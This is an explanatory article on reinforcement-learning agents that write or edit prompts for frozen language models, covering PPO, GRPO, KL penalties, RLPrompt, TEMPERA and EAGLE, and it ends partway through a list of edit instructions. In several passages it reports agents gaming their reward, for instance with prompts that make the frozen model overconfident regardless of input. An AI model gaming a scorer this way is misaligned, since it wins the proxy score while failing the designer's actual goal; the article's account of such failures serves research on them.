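# Reinforcement-learning agents that revise prompts for a frozen language model

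## The agent, the frozen model and the scorer

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, determine how probable each next token is. To get different output, one can change the weights by further training (fine-tuning), or leave them alone and change the prompt, the text the model receives.

People mostly write prompts by hand, but a second language model can also write them, and reinforcement learning can train that model to do it better. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number as a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high numbers. Here the second model, called the agent, writes some text, the frozen model responds to it, and a scorer turns the response into a number. The agent is usually much smaller than the frozen model, and training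 changes only the agent's weights. Papers also call the frozen model the environment, the task model, the worker, the student or the black-box model. The scorer can be an answer key, a test suite for code, or another language model. It can also be an encoder, which maps a text to a list of numbers (an embedding), plus a formula that computes a score from the list.

### Reasons to leave the weights alone

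Often the model is frozen because its weights are unavailable. The companies behind models such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini Pro sell access over the internet but keep the weights private, so customers can only send text and read the reply. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, call this a "fine-tuning bottleneck". Even LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small matrices inserted into a model, is impossible, because working out how to adjust the matrices requires the model's internal calculations. Soft prompts, which are trainable vectors that go into a model in place of words, are impossible for the same reason. That leaves customers with prompts written in ordinary text.

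Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, write the problem as a maximization:

P* = argmax over P of E[ g( f(P(x)), y ) ]

Here x is a question, y is its correct answer, P(x) is the question with the prompt around it, f is the frozen model and g is the scorer. The best prompt, P*, is the one with the highest average score. The formula doesn't specify how to find P*. The search is difficult because there are far too many possible prompts to try them all and, as Sayana and colleagues note, small changes of wording that make no logical difference can shift a model's performance a lot.

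Even someone who has the model's weights may prefer not to change them. Updating a model with hundreds of billions of weights takes a great deal of hardware, while training an agent with a few billion takes much less. Fine-tuning on one task can also make a model worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against this as a benefit of a separate agent, and reports that systems trained for one benchmark kept their performance on another. Switching the agent off restores the original model exactly, but while the agent runs, its text can make answers worse. The paper reports that accuracy fell on one task when an untrained agent gave the advice.

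Steering adds its own cost because every attempt by the agent needs a reply from the frozen model. Asawa and colleagues give the example of 200 training questions, with 20 passes through them and 8 attempts at each question per pass. That comes to 32,000 calls, which they estimate would cost thousands of dollars with a leading commercial model. They trained their agents with cheaper frozen models and then used the agents to steer more expensive models, which is known as transfer.

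### States, actions and rounds

Reinforcement learning needs a precise account of what the agent sees, what it can do and what happens next. The usual form is a Markov decision process. EAGLE, a system that Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding-Aligned Language Models*, built at Google, is a clean example. EAGLE's agent has a frozen model rewrite the description of an existing movie, round after round, into a description of a new movie that a particular viewer should like. The process has five parts:

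- The state is the text as it stands, in this case the current description.
- The action is what the agent writes: an edit instruction, a short text telling the frozen model how to change the description.
- The transition is the frozen model's response, a new description. The model samples its words at random, so the same instruction applied to the same description can produce different results.
- The reward is the score. In EAGLE it is zero after every round except the last, when the scorer evaluates the final description.
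- The horizon is the number of rounds, which is five.

The agent chooses its next text according to its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, averaged over starting texts, the agent's choices and the randomness of the frozen model. Because EAGLE's reward comes only at the end, the agent cannot tell from a single run which of the five edits helped and has to learn this statistically from many runs.

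"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything relevant. A movie description meets this requirement, but in a task where earlier failures matter, the state has to grow. In *Matryoshka* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), the state consists of the original question, all the guidance the agent has written so far and all the frozen model's responses. While collecting training data, the agent changes its guidance after each failed attempt, until an attempt succeeds or it reaches the limit on rounds. The shortest horizon is one step, in which the agent writes once, the frozen model responds, and the episode ends with the score.

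### What the agent revises

The agent may write the prompt itself. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trains an agent to write a static prompt, which the frozen model then uses for every question in a task. The agent is not needed after it writes the prompt.

The agent may also leave the question unchanged and add guidance, such as a hint, a plan or a list of smaller problems to solve first. Matryoshka works this way, as do the agents of Asawa and colleagues. The agent writes this per-query guidance afresh for each question, so it can tailor the guidance to the question but has to run every time.

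In EAGLE, the frozen model revises its own output by following edit instructions. The final product is the revised description, and each instruction has no further use once the model has carried it out. Each rewrite starts from the previous one, so an unwanted change in the second round can persist into the fifth, whereas a hint for one question cannot carry an error into the next question.

### Where feedback enters

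An agent can receive feedback through changes to its weights or as text in its input. During training, scores can change the weights and have a lasting effect on the agent's behavior, though this takes many scored attempts. The agent can respond immediately to a score or written criticism in its input, but the effect lasts only while that text remains there.

EAGLE's agent relies on what training stored in its weights. Its policy takes in a movie's description but not its score, so the trained agent can edit a new movie's description without the scorer. The simplest agent that Asawa and colleagues built likewise reads only a question and writes advice. They also built a version in which the agent first reads the frozen model's attempt at an answer, but not a score for that attempt.

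RLPE uses both routes. Its agent reads ten of the frozen model's answers, each marked right or wrong, and writes a prompt. Training then rewards the agent for how accurately the frozen model answers the same ten questions with that prompt. Neither the agent nor the scorer runs when the prompt is in use. Sayana and colleagues give their agent more to read: earlier prompts with their scores, and another language model's written criticism of what went wrong with those prompts.

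The choice matters when the correct answer isn't known, as when somebody is working out a real tax bill. An agent that has learned by updating its weights can still advise on that case, but one that relies on reading scores needs some examples that have already been scored.

### From a score to a better policy

Suppose EAGLE's agent had only two edit instructions, "give the hero a rival" and "move the story to Paris", and chose each with probability 0.5. The rival edit scores 0.8 on average over the frozen model's random responses, and the Paris edit scores 0.4, so the agent's average score is 0.6. An action's advantage is its average score minus the agent's average score, which is +0.2 for the rival edit and −0.2 for the Paris edit. Training should shift probability from the Paris edit to the rival edit.

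Policy-gradient methods do this by moving the agent's weights in the direction

∇J = E[ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

where J is the expected score and A is the advantage. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that makes action a more probable fastest. A positive advantage moves the weights that way and a negative one moves them the opposite way, in proportion to its size.

Suppose the agent in the example has just two weights, one per instruction, and picks each instruction with probability proportional to the exponential of its weight. Both weights start at zero. The formula gives +0.1 for the rival and −0.1 for Paris. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.55 for the rival and 0.45 for Paris, and the expected score rises from 0.60 to 0.62. Further steps continue in the same direction.

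Subtracting the average helps a good deal. Without it, a draw of the Paris edit would raise the probability of Paris, because 0.4 is positive. The rival would still win over many draws, since its updates are larger. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that subtracting such a baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing their expected direction.

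A real agent writes whole sentences instead of choosing between two options. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum, and the sentence's advantage multiplies every term in the sum.

### Why the frozen model can stay closed

The frozen model's weights appear nowhere in the update. Lambert derives this from the probability of a complete run τ, which is a product:

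p(τ) = d(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The factor d(s₀) is the probability of the starting text, each π is the probability of a choice by the agent, and each P is the probability of a response by the frozen model. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Differentiating that sum with respect to the agent's weights leaves only the log π terms, because d(s₀) and P do not depend on those weights.

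The frozen model still shapes what the agent learns, since it determines what text each instruction produces. But the training program needs only samples of that text. It needs no gradient from the scorer either, so the scorer can simply check outputs against an answer key.

The drawback of a score is that it carries very little information. A gradient through the frozen model would indicate how each part of the agent's text affected the result, while a score is one number for the whole attempt. Training therefore takes many calls to the frozen model. A training run by Singhal and colleagues involved 12,800 attempts at writing a prompt, and every prompt in the right format then had to go through the frozen model with ten questions.

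Plain policy-gradient training takes one step on a batch of attempts and then needs a new batch. Taking several steps on the same batch would save calls, but it tends to change the policy too much. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* to limit these changes. PPO uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the agent produced the batch. Once this ratio passes a limit in the direction the advantage favors, the agent gets no credit for moving it further. A common limit is 0.2 either side of 1, so in the example the rival edit could gain credit up to a probability of 0.6 before the agent needed a new batch. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, clipping the ratio this way gave an average score of 0.82, compared with −0.39 with no restraint on policy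 changes.

### The KL penalty

PPO limits the change from one batch to the next, and many small changes can still add up to a large one. The KL penalty acts on the total. It compares the current policy with a reference policy, the starting version of the agent, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ π(a | s) · log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) )

with the sum running over all actions. Training then maximizes the score minus α times D, where α sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference policy gives each of the two edits probability 0.5, a shift to 0.55 and 0.45 produces a D of only 0.005, while a shift to 0.9 and 0.1 produces 0.37.

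The best policy under this penalty has an exact form, which Li and colleagues use to train Matryoshka. Each action's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(score/α), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The rival edit has probability 0.73 when α is 0.4 and 0.98 when α is 0.1.

The score is only a proxy for what the designer wants, so an agent that maximizes it without constraint may find strange text that scores well for the wrong reasons. Keeping the agent close to a policy that writes ordinary language makes this less likely, though it can also limit the score.

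It is less clear how much the penalty matters in practice. Lambert observes that many recent projects with automatically checkable answers have dropped it, and Singhal and colleagues set it to zero. Sayana and colleagues found that its strength made little difference to their results. Their agent's prompts stayed readable anyway, which they attribute to the language ability of the model they started from. These are mostly cases where a program can check the outcome, so they are weak evidence about a scorer that is a trained model, whose errors an agent could find.

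### GRPO and groups of attempts

PPO normally trains an additional network to predict scores, and those predictions serve as the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does without that network. The agent makes several attempts at the same input, and the group's own average is the baseline. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. With four attempts:

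| Attempt | Score | Score minus average (0.5) | Advantage, after dividing by 0.22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

GRPO gives every token in an attempt that attempt's advantage. It keeps PPO's clipping and adds any KL penalty as a separate term. Asawa et al., Sayana et al. and Singhal et al. all train their agents with GRPO.

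Because of the division, scores of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47 yield exactly the same four advantages as the scores in the table, although such small gaps could easily come from the frozen model's randomness. Lambert describes this bias toward groups with little variation and a proposal to leave the division out. Scoring each attempt on several questions, as RLPE does, reduces the noise in the scores.

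If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the group contributes no gradient apart from the KL term. For an agent that steers a frozen model, this happens when a question is so easy or so hard that no wording changes the result. To filter out such questions before training, Singhal and colleagues ran strong and weak prompts over their data and kept only the questions that the frozen model answered correctly more often with the strong prompts. This removed up to half of the training set for some benchmarks.

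## RLPrompt and TEMPERA: editing classification prompts in 2022

In 2022, two research groups trained agents to improve prompts for RoBERTa-large and GPT-2, which are much smaller than the chat models that later came into common use. Both were released in 2019; RoBERTa-large has 355 million weights, and the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. Neither was trained to follow instructions. The agents mostly worked on prompts for classification tasks, such as deciding whether a movie review is positive or negative.

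RoBERTa was trained to guess words blanked out of ordinary text, so it can classify a review by filling in a blank. In "The food is delicious. It was ___", the prompt is "It was", and one compares the probabilities RoBERTa assigns to the label words (also called verbalizers) "great" and "terrible". Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *RLPROMPT* that on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from movie reviews, RoBERTa-large was right 82.8% of the time with the prompt "It was" and 91.7% with "Absolutely".

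### RLPrompt: choosing one token at a time

RLPrompt's agent writes a static prompt of fixed length, two or five tokens in the classification experiments. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts. The state is the prompt so far, and the action is the next token. As in EAGLE, the agent receives a reward only after the complete prompt is tested on the frozen model.

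The agent is distilGPT-2, which has 82 million weights. Training changes only a network of 3.1 million weights just before the output layer.

An obvious reward is the probability that the frozen model gives to the correct label word. Deng and colleagues found that an agent could exploit this with prompts that made the frozen model extremely sure of one label, whatever the input. They therefore scored each prompt on examples from every class. For each example they computed

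gap = log P(correct label word) − log P(strongest wrong label word)

which is positive when the answer is right. The reward is

R = λ₁ · Σ min(0, gap), if any answer is wrong

R = λ₂ · Σ gap, if every answer is right

with λ₂ larger than λ₁. Take λ₁ = 1.2 and λ₂ = 2.0, one of the pairs of values in the paper. A prompt that always favors "great" might have a gap of +3 on a positive review and −2 on a negative one. Its reward is 1.2 × (0 − 2) = −2.4, so the confidence on the positive review earns nothing. A prompt with modest gaps of +0.5 and +0.4 earns 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8.

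Some inputs are easier than others, which makes raw rewards hard to compare. RLPrompt therefore rescales the rewards within each batch of prompts, much as GRPO does within a group of attempts. It trains the agent with soft Q-learning, which adjusts the agent's score for each possible next token until the score reflects the reward that token leads to. In preliminary experiments, soft Q-learning often did better than policy gradients.

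Finding a five-token prompt took 12,000 training steps with 16 prompts each, or 192,000 prompts. On a task with 32 labelled examples, the frozen model had to produce about six million answers. This was practical because RoBERTa-large is small and ran locally, and an experiment took about four hours on one gaming graphics card. Calculating the reward also requires the probabilities of the label words, so a service that returns only text would not work.

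Deng and colleagues used only 16 labelled examples per class for training and another 16 for choosing between prompts. They averaged results over five such samples, with three runs on each. Across seven sentiment and news tasks, RLPrompt's five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for fine-tuning all of RoBERTa-large on the same examples and 68.6% for human-written prompts.

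Fine-tuning scored higher on all four additional tasks, averaging 84.1% against 68.0%. Most of these tasks have more classes and so more training examples, which helps fine-tuning, but it also scored higher on the one task with only two classes and 32 examples.

### Prompts that nobody would write

The best prompts were often ungrammatical. For example, the agent wrote "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" to turn positive reviews into negative ones or the reverse. With another prompt, "imentariesariesaryary", RoBERTa-large sorted news articles into four topics with 80% accuracy.

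Some of the agent's prompts are understandable. Its sentiment prompts often contained words like "Absolutely", "Totally" and "downright", which people naturally put before opinions such as "great" or "terrible". Its news prompts often contained "News", "Staff" and "Reports".

To measure how much requiring readable prompts would lower performance, Deng and colleagues restricted the agent to the 20 tokens to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probability at each position. They tested this on rewriting reviews with the largest GPT-2 and scored the results on a combination of preserved content, correct sentiment and grammar. The unrestricted prompts averaged 61.4 and the restricted ones about 47.

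This result doesn't show that readable prompts are worse in general. In the same test, three human-written prompts scored 62.3, 50.5 and 47.4, while the agent's three unrestricted prompts scored 62.8, 62.6 and 58.9. The best human-written prompt, a plain request for a rewrite, was almost as good as the agent's best, though much longer than five tokens. The restricted agent produced prompts like "I love my life (", which is fairly fluent but isn't an instruction. The restriction probably made a good short prompt harder to find.

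It is also unclear how much the reinforcement learning contributed. In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) drew 160 random strings of tokens, tried each on 64 labelled examples and kept the best. Over nine classification tasks, this came within 1% of methods in which a language model proposes the prompts. It beat the human-written prompt "Answer:" by about 10% in relative terms. Lu and colleagues didn't compare it with RLPrompt, but part of what RLPrompt does is try far more strings and keep the best. Deng and colleagues found that random five-token prompts did badly at rewriting reviews, but they didn't select the best of a large number.

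Ungrammatical prompts still worked well on a later model, but RLPrompt was no longer a good way to find them. Jianyu Wang, one of RLPrompt's lead authors, ran it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model trained to follow instructions. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) report in *Evolving Prompts In-Context* that RLPrompt averaged 67.5% on six tasks, below the 69.6% from a prompt with one worked example. The average rose to 77.5% when they used an evolutionary search to delete tokens from that example, which left it close to nonsense.

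### Moving the prompts to other models

An ungrammatical prompt is still text, so any model can take it as input, whereas a soft prompt is made of vectors that fit only the model they were trained with. Deng and colleagues reused two-token text prompts for SST-2 across three sizes of RoBERTa and four of GPT-2.

RoBERTa-large reached 90.5% accuracy with prompts trained on the medium GPT-2, compared with 90.7% with prompts trained on RoBERTa-large itself. Prompts transferred less well from a large model to a small one. The small GPT-2 reached 69.6% with prompts trained on the large GPT-2, compared with 80.5% with its own. (These figures follow the axis labels of the paper's heatmap, because its caption swaps the axes and contradicts the text.) Deng and colleagues suggested training prompts on a small model to save compute, then using them with a larger one.

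Prompts with words like "Absolutely" may work across models partly because these words appear before opinions in English training text. More elaborate prompts could be less portable. "Absolutely VERY absolute VERY absolute" scored 92.7% with RoBERTa-large but only 73.8% with the large GPT-2, compared with 87.8% for "Absolutely" alone on that same GPT-2 model.

Other experiments make transfer look less dependable. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) studied AutoPrompt, which picks tokens using the frozen model's gradients, on completing facts such as where Dante was born. Prompts trained with the base version of BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, had 50.1% accuracy on that model. On the large version of T5, another early language model, they had 32.3%, compared with 42.0% for T5's own prompts. The prompts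 that transferred better contained more real English words.

*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) tested 100 mostly unintelligible prompts, optimized on the open model Vicuna, on a range of open and commercial models. GPT-4 judged whether each response answered the original, readable prompt. More than half of the prompts got the top rating on every model except Claude 3 Haiku.

Readable prompts can also fail when moved to another model. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) moved prompts for chess puzzles between recent models. Automatic search methods, rather than a trained agent, had produced the prompts, which were mostly ordinary advice and worked examples. Of 49 transfers, 31 improved on the receiving model's basic prompt, 16 did worse and two made no difference. The prompt that most improved results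 on its own model hurt them on five of the seven others. Even a readable prompt therefore needs to be tested again on each new model.

### TEMPERA: editing a human prompt

The agent in *TEMPERA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) edits a human-written prompt over eight rounds. It does this separately for each query, whereas RLPrompt's classification agent writes one static prompt. The frozen model is again RoBERTa-large.

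The starting prompt has an instruction, four worked examples with their labels, and the question. The agent can make several kinds of edit:

- It can swap two phrases of the instruction, delete one or add one. Adding means repeating a phrase that is already there, as in "Given text, given text, classify whether it is good or bad."
- It can swap worked examples. With four in the prompt and a pool of 16, there are 6 ways to exchange two of the four and 48 ways to bring in a new one.
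- It can change the label words, for instance from "positive" and "negative" to "great" and "terrible", in a worked example or in the question.

TEMPERA's agent chooses from a list of possible edits and never writes a new sentence. For an instruction with six phrases, it has 27 possible edits, plus edits to the examples and label words, whereas RLPrompt's agent chooses among about 50,000 tokens at each step.

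TEMPERA's state is the frozen model's last hidden states, the numbers the model computes for the prompt's text just before it predicts a word. These numbers may vary very little between questions, so TEMPERA rescales them using a running average and standard deviation. The policy is a small attention network that weighs the candidates against each other and can favor worked examples that resemble the question. Zhang and colleagues trained it with PPO.

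This setup needs RoBERTa's internal values, though not its gradients, so it can't use a commercial service that returns only text. The agent also reruns the frozen model after each edit, so one classification takes about nine passes instead of one.

### Rewards by score difference

TEMPERA's scorer resembles RLPrompt's. During training it computes

s = 2.0 · log P(correct label word) − 1.8 · log P(strongest wrong label word)

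so a better prompt for a question has a higher s. Only the final prompt answers the question, but reinforcement learning adds up rewards from every round. If each round simply earned its current score, the agent would have a reason to reach a decent prompt early and leave it alone.

Suppose the starting prompt scores 0.40 and three edits lead to scores of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.70, which sum to 1.75. Another run reaches 0.65 on its first edit and stays there, for a sum of 1.95. The second run gets more reward even though its final prompt scores lower.

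Zhang and colleagues instead reward the change in score:

r_t = s_t − s_(t−1)

In the first run the rewards are +0.15, −0.05 and +0.20, which sum to 0.30. That is the final score minus the initial one, 0.70 − 0.40. It always works out this way, because every score in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + (s₃ − s₂) = s₃ − s₀

The agent can't change s₀, so it earns the most total reward by reaching the highest final score. The second run now earns 0.25, less than the first. A single reward of 0.30 at the end would give the same total, but here the agent finds out right away that the second edit did harm.

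The equality is exact only without discounting. TEMPERA uses a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces a reward by 1% for each round of delay. The three rewards then sum to about 0.297, and the agent very slightly favors early improvements.

### Why the agent undid its own edits

The agent tended to change prompt A into prompt B and then back into A. The score differences cancel, so it gains essentially nothing and uses up two of its eight rounds. If the policy takes in only the current hidden states, it can escape this loop only by chance, because when it returns to A, its input and the probabilities of its edits are the same as before.

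TEMPERA therefore also gives the policy the list of edits made so far. The policy can then distinguish starting with prompt A from returning to A after a change to B, and it can learn to do something else the second time. The list also shows how many rounds remain, which the best edit can depend on and which can't be determined from the current prompt alone.

Zhang and colleagues call this crucial to TEMPERA's success, along with the rescaling of states and rewards. Their ablation experiments, which remove or vary one part at a time, don't measure how much it contributed.

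### How well TEMPERA worked

Zhang and colleagues used the same experimental design as RLPrompt, with 16 training examples per class, and averaged their results over four runs. They report lower figures for RLPrompt than those in the final version of the RLPrompt paper, so the table includes both.

| Task | Fine-tuning | RLPrompt in Zhang and colleagues | RLPrompt in Deng and colleagues | TEMPERA |
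| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (movie reviews) | 80.6 | 90.1 | 92.5 | 91.9 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 88.7 | 93.9 | 95.1 | 92.6 |
| MR (movie reviews) | 67.4 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 88.0 |
| CR (product reviews) | 73.3 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 91.1 |
| AG News (four topics) | 84.9 | 77.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 |
| Average | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.9 | 89.8 |

TEMPERA's average lead over RLPrompt is 2.8 points with the lower figures and 0.9 with the final ones. With the final figures, its 1.8-point gain on SST-2 also becomes a small loss. TEMPERA had more labelled data because its pool of 16 worked examples was separate from the training set. On a two-class task, it had 48 labelled examples instead of 32.

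TEMPERA's lead over fine-tuning is much larger on these tasks, but fine-tuning did better on three of the five tasks that compare two sentences. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, TEMPERA scored 45.2%, below both fine-tuning (47.8%) and a human-written prompt (51.7%).

The TEMPERA paper makes two claims about data efficiency, 4x and 5.33x. Both refer to the number of labelled examples needed to match fine-tuning, not the number of calls to the frozen model. The 4x figure comes from a curve averaged over four tasks (SST-2, MR, AG News and RTE, a sentence-pair task), on which TEMPERA matches fine-tuning with a quarter of the examples. Curves for individual tasks range from about 4x on Yelp to almost 8x on SST-2. The abstract presents 5.33x as an average, but the paper never derives it. It may come from averaging 4, 4 and 8. With 512 examples per class,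 fine-tuning nearly caught up on SST-2 and was ahead on AG News.

### What readable edits gained

When the trained agent edits a prompt for a new question, it receives no correct label and, like EAGLE's agent, no score. To measure the value of editing for each question, Zhang and colleagues trained a version that couldn't use the question. Accuracy on AG News was 81.3% with this version and 84.3% with the normal one. The difference was 0.8 points on MR and zero on SST-2.

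The version of TEMPERA that ignores the question is the fairest one to compare with RLPrompt, because both produce static prompts. It scored 92.0% on SST-2, 87.4% on MR and 81.3% on AG News, against 92.5%, 87.1% and 80.2% for RLPrompt. The scores are nearly tied, even though TEMPERA's prompts included worked examples. Keeping the prompt readable didn't reduce accuracy here, but it probably wasn't the source of TEMPERA's advantage either.

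In an ablation of edit types, an agent that could only swap worked examples got 82.2% on AG News. Allowing it to change label words raised this to 84.3%, and allowing instruction edits raised it to 85.5%. On SST-2 and MR, all the edit types together scored only 1.2 points higher than example swaps alone, which is within the variation between runs. The size of the pool hardly mattered. Using eight worked examples instead of four raised accuracy slightly on SST-2 and MR but lowered it on AG News, where the longer prompts exceeded RoBERTa's limit of 512 tokens.

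The clearer benefits of editing were practical, since a person could supply a sensible starting prompt and the agent had far fewer options to search. Someone could also read the edited prompt and see, for example, that "positive" had become "great", though not why the agent preferred that word. A fixed set of edits prevents an agent from writing fluent prompts of its own, as later agents do.

RLPrompt still has one advantage over TEMPERA because it produces a short prompt that works without the agent and that anyone can try on another model. TEMPERA's agent takes RoBERTa-large's hidden states as input, so it would need retraining to edit prompts for a different model.

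## EAGLE: how the agent revises a movie description

Tennenholtz and colleagues built EAGLE's scorer from people's ratings of existing movies, because nobody can label a description of a movie that doesn't exist as correct or incorrect. RLPrompt and TEMPERA improved prompts for questions with known answers, so their scorers could check the frozen model's output against a label.

EAGLE was designed to find content gaps, which are items that don't exist yet, are unlike what does exist, and would benefit a platform's users and creators. A video site that found one could describe it to people who make videos. In the general version, a gap's value is the sum of its benefit to users, its benefit to creators and its distance from existing content. The movie experiments left out the creators and involved one user at a time, starting from an existing movie. The agent has to revise that movie's description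 so that it describes a movie that the user would like and that isn't too close to any real one.

### From ratings to a score

The ratings come from MovieLens 25M, a public dataset in which 162,541 users gave 25 million ratings, from 1 to 5, to 62,423 movies. Tennenholtz and colleagues used matrix factorization, which assigns a list of numbers to every user and every movie and adjusts them until a user's numbers and a movie's numbers together predict that user's rating of that movie. They solved for the users' numbers while holding the movies' numbers fixed, then did the reverse, and kept alternating.

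The prediction is a dot product, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. If the user and the movie each had two numbers, (0.9, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.3), the dot product would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.60. A higher result means the user should like the movie more.

These are behavioral embeddings, because they reflect only what people did and use no information about plot, genre or cast. Two movies end up close together if the same people liked them. The individual numbers in an embedding have no labels. One number might happen to track a taste for action movies, but the fitting doesn't require it.

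A new movie has no ratings, so matrix factorization can't give it a behavioral embedding. An encoder estimates the embedding from a description of the movie, in effect predicting how audiences would have rated it. To build the encoder, Tennenholtz and colleagues used Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, to write a description of each real movie, with a plot, five reasons someone might like it and five reasons someone might not. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano-2, a model with 3.25 billion weights, to output a movie's behavioral embedding from its description. They report that the encoder worked well on descriptions held back from training, but those were all descriptions of real movies.

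The scorer directly uses an embedding of the user derived from past ratings. The agent instead reads a written profile, which Gemini produced from the user's list of rated movies, with lines such as "Prefers films that have a positive and uplifting tone." To check how much of the embedding's information the profiles preserve, Tennenholtz and colleagues trained another encoder to predict a user's embedding from the profile. For users it hadn't trained on, the average error was smaller than the average distance between neighboring users, so the profiles seem to carry much of the same information.

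The score, or utility, of a description with embedding z is

U(z) = ⟨z_u, z⟩ + λ · (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

where z_u is the user's embedding, ⟨z_u, z⟩ is the dot product, and the three d's are the distances from z to the three nearest existing movies. The number λ sets how much novelty counts. Suppose the dot product is 0.6, the distances are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and λ is 0.1. Then the score is 0.6 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9) = 0.8.

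A near-copy of a popular movie, with a dot product of 0.7 and distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, scores lower, at 0.75. The agent should therefore prefer the more original movie, even though the user would probably enjoy it a little less. If λ were 0.05, the near-copy would score higher, at 0.725 compared with 0.70 for the original movie.

### The alternative: find a point and decode it

Since the score is a formula over embeddings, one could first search for the best-scoring embedding and then use a decoder to turn it into a movie description. Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023) had already built such a decoder, the embedding language model (ELM), in *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models*.

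An ELM is a language model that accepts an embedding as part of its prompt. Language models convert each token to a vector before processing it. A small added network, the adapter, converts a movie's embedding to the same kind of vector, so the prompt can contain "Describe the plot of" followed by the movie's embedding instead of its title. Training first changes only the adapter, until it produces vectors that the language model can use, and then changes the whole model. In the movie experiments, these two stages took 20,000 and 300,000 steps. A larger model that was given the titles wrote the target answers.

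Tennenholtz and colleagues tested an ELM on movies that don't exist by giving it points between the embeddings of two real movies, one of which was always *Forrest Gump*. They then encoded its output and measured how close the result was to the original point. The two were generally close, but less so for points farther from both movies. The gap also tended to grow as they moved a movie's embedding further in a direction such as "funnier".

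A more basic difficulty with searching for the best point is that the utility above has no maximum. For the user at (0.9, 0.2), a point at (9, 2) has a dot product of 8.5, and a point at (90, 20) has one of 85. The distances to existing movies grow as well, so the score keeps rising as the search moves outward, even though no movie corresponds to points that far away. Real descriptions probably occupy a thin, curved part of the embedding space, called a manifold, much as cities occupy only the surface of the Earth. The midpoint of a straight line between London and Sydney is deep underground, and the best-scoring point in an embedding space can similarly be far from any real description. A decoder will still produce some text for that point, but the text's embedding will be somewhere else, with a different score.

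Tennenholtz and colleagues consider two remedies. One is to search only within a small radius of real movies, which is safer but rules out the more original ideas. The other is to estimate the shape of the manifold and measure distances along it. Known methods for this require the decoder's derivatives at each point, which take a lot of computation when the decoder is a large language model.

The kind of embedding matters too. The 2023 work's movie tasks used embeddings of plot descriptions and reviews, which contained information about the story. EAGLE's embeddings come only from ratings, so a decoder has to guess the story from who liked the movie. Later decoders have mostly used text embeddings, which are easier to decode. *SemCSE-Multi* (2025) reconstructs summaries of scientific papers from embeddings of those summaries. *ctELM* (2026) produces plausible descriptions of hypothetical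 clinical trials by blending or perturbing embeddings of real ones. Both show that decoding can work outside movies, but they are weak evidence that it would work on embeddings of behavior, such as ratings.

### Searching in text instead

EAGLE edits a description, runs the new description through the encoder and computes the score, without decoding anything. Every point it considers is the embedding of an actual text, so it can't end up at a point with no description. An encoder is also easier to train than a decoder, because it only has to output a short list of numbers.

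EAGLE avoids embeddings that no text can produce, but the score can still be wrong. The encoder assigns an embedding to any text, including text unlike every description it trained on, and that embedding may be inaccurate.

Because EAGLE leaves the writing to the frozen model, users can add a budget or a shooting location to the descriptions by changing that model's prompt, whereas an ELM would need new training data. An ELM searches much faster, though, because it can compare points in embedding space with simple arithmetic and writes only one description. It can also move in any direction in that space, while EAGLE can reach only the points that some sequence of edit instructions leads to.

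### What happens in a round

At the start of each round, the agent reads the current plot, the reasons to like and dislike the movie, and the user's profile. Its prompt calls for one specific change from one of five categories: plot, characters, visual style and storytelling, themes, or audience appeal.

The frozen model then receives the instruction and the current description, and its prompt requires a plot "notably different" from the current one. The model writes the new plot first, then new reasons to like the movie and new reasons to dislike it. It doesn't get the user's profile, so its only information about the user comes from the agent's instruction. It gets the original movie only in the first round.

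The appendix of the EAGLE paper includes eleven movies with the agent's five instructions and the final text, though not the versions in between. One starts from *Scream 2*, in which Sidney Prescott is at college when a killer in a Ghostface mask begins attacking students. The user likes action, comedy and movies from the 1990s. The agent gave these instructions:

1. Add a romance between Sidney and a fellow student.
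2. Move the story somewhere else, such as a secluded island.
3. Hold special screenings for fans of the 1990s and early 2000s.
4. Add a romance between Anya and Liam.
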